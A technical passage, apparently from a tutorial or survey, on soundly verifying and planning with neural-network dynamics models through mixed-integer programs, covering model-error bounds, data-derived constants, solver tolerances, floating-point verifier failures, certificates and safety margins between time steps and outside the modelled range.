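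*Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) proves that every trajectory of the plant is also a trajectory of the disturbed model, as long as it stays in the region where ε is valid. The theorem is for continuous time, but the same argument works for discrete steps. We take dₜ to be the difference between the plant's next state and the network's prediction, which is at most ε by assumption. If the disturbed program has no bad solution, neither the model nor the plant has a bad trajectory.

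The disturbance adds one continuous variable per state variable at each step, and no binary variables. The pendulum needs only one per step, because its sine network affects the angle only through the velocity. The larger effect is that the search becomes harder. The constants L and U have to allow for the disturbances, so more neurons may be unstable, and the starting state no longer determines the trajectory. Over eight steps, the pendulum program has ten free inputs instead of two, and the number of on/off patterns can grow quickly with the number of inputs. When ε is small, though, the disturbances may switch few extra neurons.

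The program is also no longer exact, because a solution may rely on a sequence of errors that never occurs in the plant. Any violation it reports therefore needs to be checked on a simulator or the plant.

In planning, the constraints have to hold for the worst error dₜ, because if dₜ were just another unknown, the solver would choose whichever errors help the plan. This usually means keeping the predicted states some distance inside their limits. Such a margin might have kept the reservoir plans from crossing their safety thresholds. But a margin covers only the errors included in its calculation. Hu, Lan and Liu calculate theirs from the spacing of the states they sampled and the looseness of their bounds on the network, with no term for the difference between the network and the vehicle.

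### Finding a worst-case error

Akintunde and colleagues allow any measure of error for the dynamics network and suggest the average over a representative sample. The average cannot serve as the bound ε, because it can be small even if a few predictions are badly wrong. The largest error in a test set is a better choice, but the error may be larger between test points. Solvers are good at finding such points, since they search the whole region for a violation or a plan with a low objective value.

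In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) checked a network that predicts 50 future states of a simple nonlinear system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. They certified the network over 99.03% of the region but still found 29 points where the error exceeded their tolerance of 0.1.

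If the plant's equations are known, the error bound ε can be proved. For a network with one input, such as the pendulum's sine network, the proof needs only basic calculus. Between adjacent kinks the network is a straight line aθ + b, so its error is largest either at a kink or where cos θ = a. Checking those points gives the worst-case error.

With more inputs, Abate and colleagues alternate between training and checking. An SMT solver that handles nonlinear arithmetic searches the region for a state where the error exceeds ε. If it finds one, they add it to the training data and train again. If it proves that none exists, ε is a valid error bound.

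SMT solvers are slow on larger networks, so Mathiesen and colleagues divide the region into boxes. In each box they replace the plant's equations with a linear approximation and a proven bound on its error. A neural network verifier can then compare the network with the linear approximation. If the verifier finds a violation that disappears under the true equations, or the approximation is too loose, they split the box. They certified all ten of their test networks with three layers of 64 neurons. The hardest, a spacecraft model with seven state variables, took 95 seconds. The SMT-based method reached its one-hour limit on eight of the ten.

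Often there are no equations, only data. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use

ε = L_err · b + e,

where e is the largest error on the training points, b is the greatest distance from any point in the region to its nearest training point, and L_err is a Lipschitz constant of the error itself. The first term covers how much the error can grow between training points. In their illustration, L_err is 0.19, b is 0.36 and e is 0.12, which gives ε = 0.19.

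The weak point is L_err, which cannot be measured directly. Knuth and colleagues sample many pairs of points, record the steepest slopes and use extreme value statistics to estimate an upper limit. The estimate is high enough only with a chosen probability, and that probability is strictly guaranteed only as the number of pairs tends to infinity. Their full planner needs three such constants, so 95% confidence in each gives about 86% overall. The method also assumes a deterministic plant, because two different outcomes from the same state and action would make the slope infinite. Good coverage also takes a lot of data. The pendulum's dynamics depend on three inputs (angle, velocity and torque), so halving b takes about eight times as many points.

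Even so, a probabilistic ε is far better than none. In tests on a simulated quadrotor and robot arm, the systems could fail to follow their plans and become unsafe when the planner used the same learned dynamics without the error bound.

### Constants taken from data

Constants recorded from training data, like those of Liu and colleagues, can make a proof wrong. Suppose the controller in the small loop has failed and always outputs zero, the starting state lies between 0 and 0.3, and states of 1 or more are unsafe. If the simulations cover starting states only up to 0.24, the largest recorded pre-activation is 0.74. With U = 0.74, the next state can be at most 0.98, so the solver reports that the loop is safe. But from a start of 0.3, the state reaches 1.1.

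If the encoding excludes trajectories that don't resemble the data, finding no solution shows only that no bad trajectory resembles the data. That leaves out the trajectories that matter for a proof, whereas in planning the exclusion can at worst rule out a good plan.

Using recorded ranges to remove binary variables can cause a different error. With the controller working again, the dynamics neuron's pre-activation stays between 0.3 and 0.5 in simulations from starting states between −0.2 and 1, so the neuron appears to be always on. If the modeller replaces its four inequalities with v = p, the program predicts a next state of −1.5 from a start of −1, but the network gives −0.5. This wrong prediction could also mislead a planner. Keeping the constraint v ≥ 0 prevents the error.

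Ranges recorded from data can still be good guesses to start a proof from. The modeller takes the neurons in order, layer by layer and step by step, and uses the solver to check whether each pre-activation can leave its recorded range while all the earlier ones stay inside theirs. If none can, the ranges are valid, because any trajectory that left them would have to do so at some neuron first. If one can, the modeller widens its range and continues.

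### Solver tolerances

Solvers calculate with rounded numbers, so they accept solutions that slightly violate the constraints. By default, Gurobi treats a variable's value as an integer if it is within 0.00001 of one, and a constraint as satisfied if the violation is at most 0.000001, according to its *Tolerances and User-Scaling*.

Large constants magnify the effect of the integrality tolerance. If the solver accepts s = 0.00001 as zero and U = 10,000, the constraint y ≤ Us lets a neuron that should be off pass 0.1 to the next layer. With U = 10, it could pass at most 0.0001. Gurobi gives a similar example with a constant of a million, where a variable that should be zero reaches 9.999. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls this effect "trickle flow" and describes a setting meant to reduce it. Indicator constraints can also give more accurate solutions, but often make the solver take longer.

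The second tolerance acts like a small disturbance at every step. In the small loop, a violation of one millionth in each next-state equation can move the state from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps, although the network itself would keep it at −0.5. Gurobi's search does not target such solutions, but it may accept one.

These errors produce false alarms, which the modeller can catch by running the real networks from the solution's starting state. When the solver returns "infeasible", there is no starting state to run, so a wrong result is harder to detect.

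A solver can wrongly report that a feasible problem is infeasible. Gurobi's documentation describes a linear program with an optimum of about −4,497. Multiplying its columns by random factors of up to 100 million leaves the problem mathematically the same, but the solver then reported it as infeasible or unbounded. Stricter tolerances are not a sure remedy, since AIMMS's *GUROBI MIP Integrality* warns that Gurobi may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible if the tolerance is too small. Better scaling is safer, and Gurobi recommends keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude of one another. Tight values of L and U make this much easier.

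### Wrong verdicts in practice

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for mistakes in MIPVerify, a verifier that uses this mixed-integer encoding with Gurobi. They dimmed images until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the classification, then searched for a small change that did. They found such a change in 82 of 320 cases. This rate is a poor guide to how often the verifier errs in ordinary use, because they chose images that it could barely prove robust.

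Part of the discrepancy came from rounding in the classifiers. A computer rounds after every operation, so the result depends on the order of the additions, and the same network gives slightly different outputs on different hardware. For one dataset, the search succeeded on 25 of 32 images with a fast graphics-card algorithm and on 12 with the standard processor version.

Rounding can also cause large errors. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents artificial networks with very large weights for which MIPVerify reported "infeasible" although a counterexample existed, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as the solver.

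Some tools try to avoid the mismatch by analysing the network's program code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight of them on 912 problems. PeSCo wrongly reported that a property held in 10 cases in its basic configuration and 27 in another. ESBMC made no mistakes in its basic configuration but ran out of time or memory on 750 problems.

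### Margins, exact arithmetic and certificates

The simplest precaution is to prove slightly more than necessary, for example by enlarging the unsafe set. In all of Jia and Rinard's successful cases, the image that the final search started from was within 0.00032 of being misclassified, so a modest margin would probably have stopped them. Jia and Rinard stress that a margin guarantees nothing, and Zombori and colleagues' networks would have passed verification even with one.

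For a controller, the modeller can also bound the rounding error in the action and add it to the disturbance. This error is usually tiny compared with the dynamics network's error, so a closed-loop proof that already allows for ε needs only a slightly larger margin.

Exact arithmetic removes rounding from the solver by calculating with fractions, but Jia and Rinard expect this to be slow. They also point out that L and U would have to be calculated exactly, and that the answer would hold only for a network that runs without rounding, which no standard library provides. Two alternatives are to round every bound in the safe direction or to change the network. A quantised network restricts its numbers to a coarse grid, so it can be computed with integer arithmetic, which is fully specified. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas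 encode this arithmetic bit for bit, so the mixed-integer program matches what the processor does.

A certificate lets us check a verdict without trusting the solver. For a violation, the trajectory itself is the certificate. For "infeasible", it is the search tree with a short proof for every branch. Suppose the solver reports that the small loop, with its controller working, cannot reach x₁ ≥ 0.6 from any start between −1 and 1. Since x₁ = 2v₀ − 0.5, this would need v₀ ≥ 0.55. The proof has two branches:

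- If r₀ = 0, the constraint v₀ ≤ r₀ gives v₀ ≤ 0.
- If r₀ = 1, the constraints give v₀ ≤ x₀ − y₀ + 0.5. Adding y₀ ≥ x₀ gives v₀ ≤ 0.5.

Both contradict v₀ ≥ 0.55. In a larger program, the certificate lists a non-negative multiplier for each constraint, such that the multiplied constraints add up to a contradiction. A small program can check the sum using exact fractions. The sum follows from the constraints whatever non-negative multipliers are used, so bad rounding by the solver may make a proof fail the check but cannot make a false proof pass.

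Certificates can be very large because the branch-and-bound tree may have millions of branches. They prove only that the program as written has no solution, so the constants L and U need their own certificates. If those constants are wrong, even a correct proof about the program does not support the guarantee.

### Between time steps

Akinwande and colleagues define the unsafe states separately for each step from 0 to T, so nothing restricts the state between steps. A vehicle that travels at 20 metres per second and is checked every tenth of a second moves two metres between checks, so it could drive through a barrier one metre thick without being inside it at either check. Widening the barrier by one metre on every side solves this, because some check must fall within a metre of any collision. Halving the time step would halve the extra width but double the number of steps.

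Limits on acceleration allow much smaller margins. Under the pendulum's equations, its velocity changes by at most 1.05 per step of 1/20 second, so its acceleration is at most 21. If the acceleration is at most a and the time step is δ, then between two checks the angle can exceed the larger checked value by at most aδ²/8, which is 0.0066 here. Tightening the angle limit by 0.007 is therefore enough, provided the checked values are correct.

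The pendulum's formula is itself an approximation, because it moves the pendulum at its new velocity for the whole step. In the first step of the two-step counterexample, the velocity changes from 0.115 to −0.079, and the formula puts the angle at 0.045. A pendulum whose velocity changed steadily during the step would end at about 0.050. The 0.005 difference is more than 20 times the angle error caused by the sine network. An ε proved against the formula therefore covers a physical pendulum only if it also includes the time-stepping error. Abate and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping the model in continuous time, but they then need a different kind of verifier instead of a mixed-integer program.

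### Outside the modelled range

The constants L and U and the error bound ε are usually valid only for a limited range of states and actions. A ReLU network continues in a straight line beyond its outermost kink, and that line can be far from the true function. A network trained to approximate sine on angles from −π to π will have a slope of about −1 at the upper end. At an angle of 6 it would return roughly −2.9, while the true sine is −0.28.

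In verification, the modeller can run the earlier search for a first exit from the range with the disturbances included. If the solver finds no exit, the plant stays within that range, where the model is reliable, up to step T.

Knuth and colleagues apply the same idea to planning. They trust the model only within a certain distance of its training data and require every planned state to lie at least ε inside the edge of that region. Since the plant ends each step within ε of the model's prediction, its next state is still in the region, and the error bound holds for the following step.
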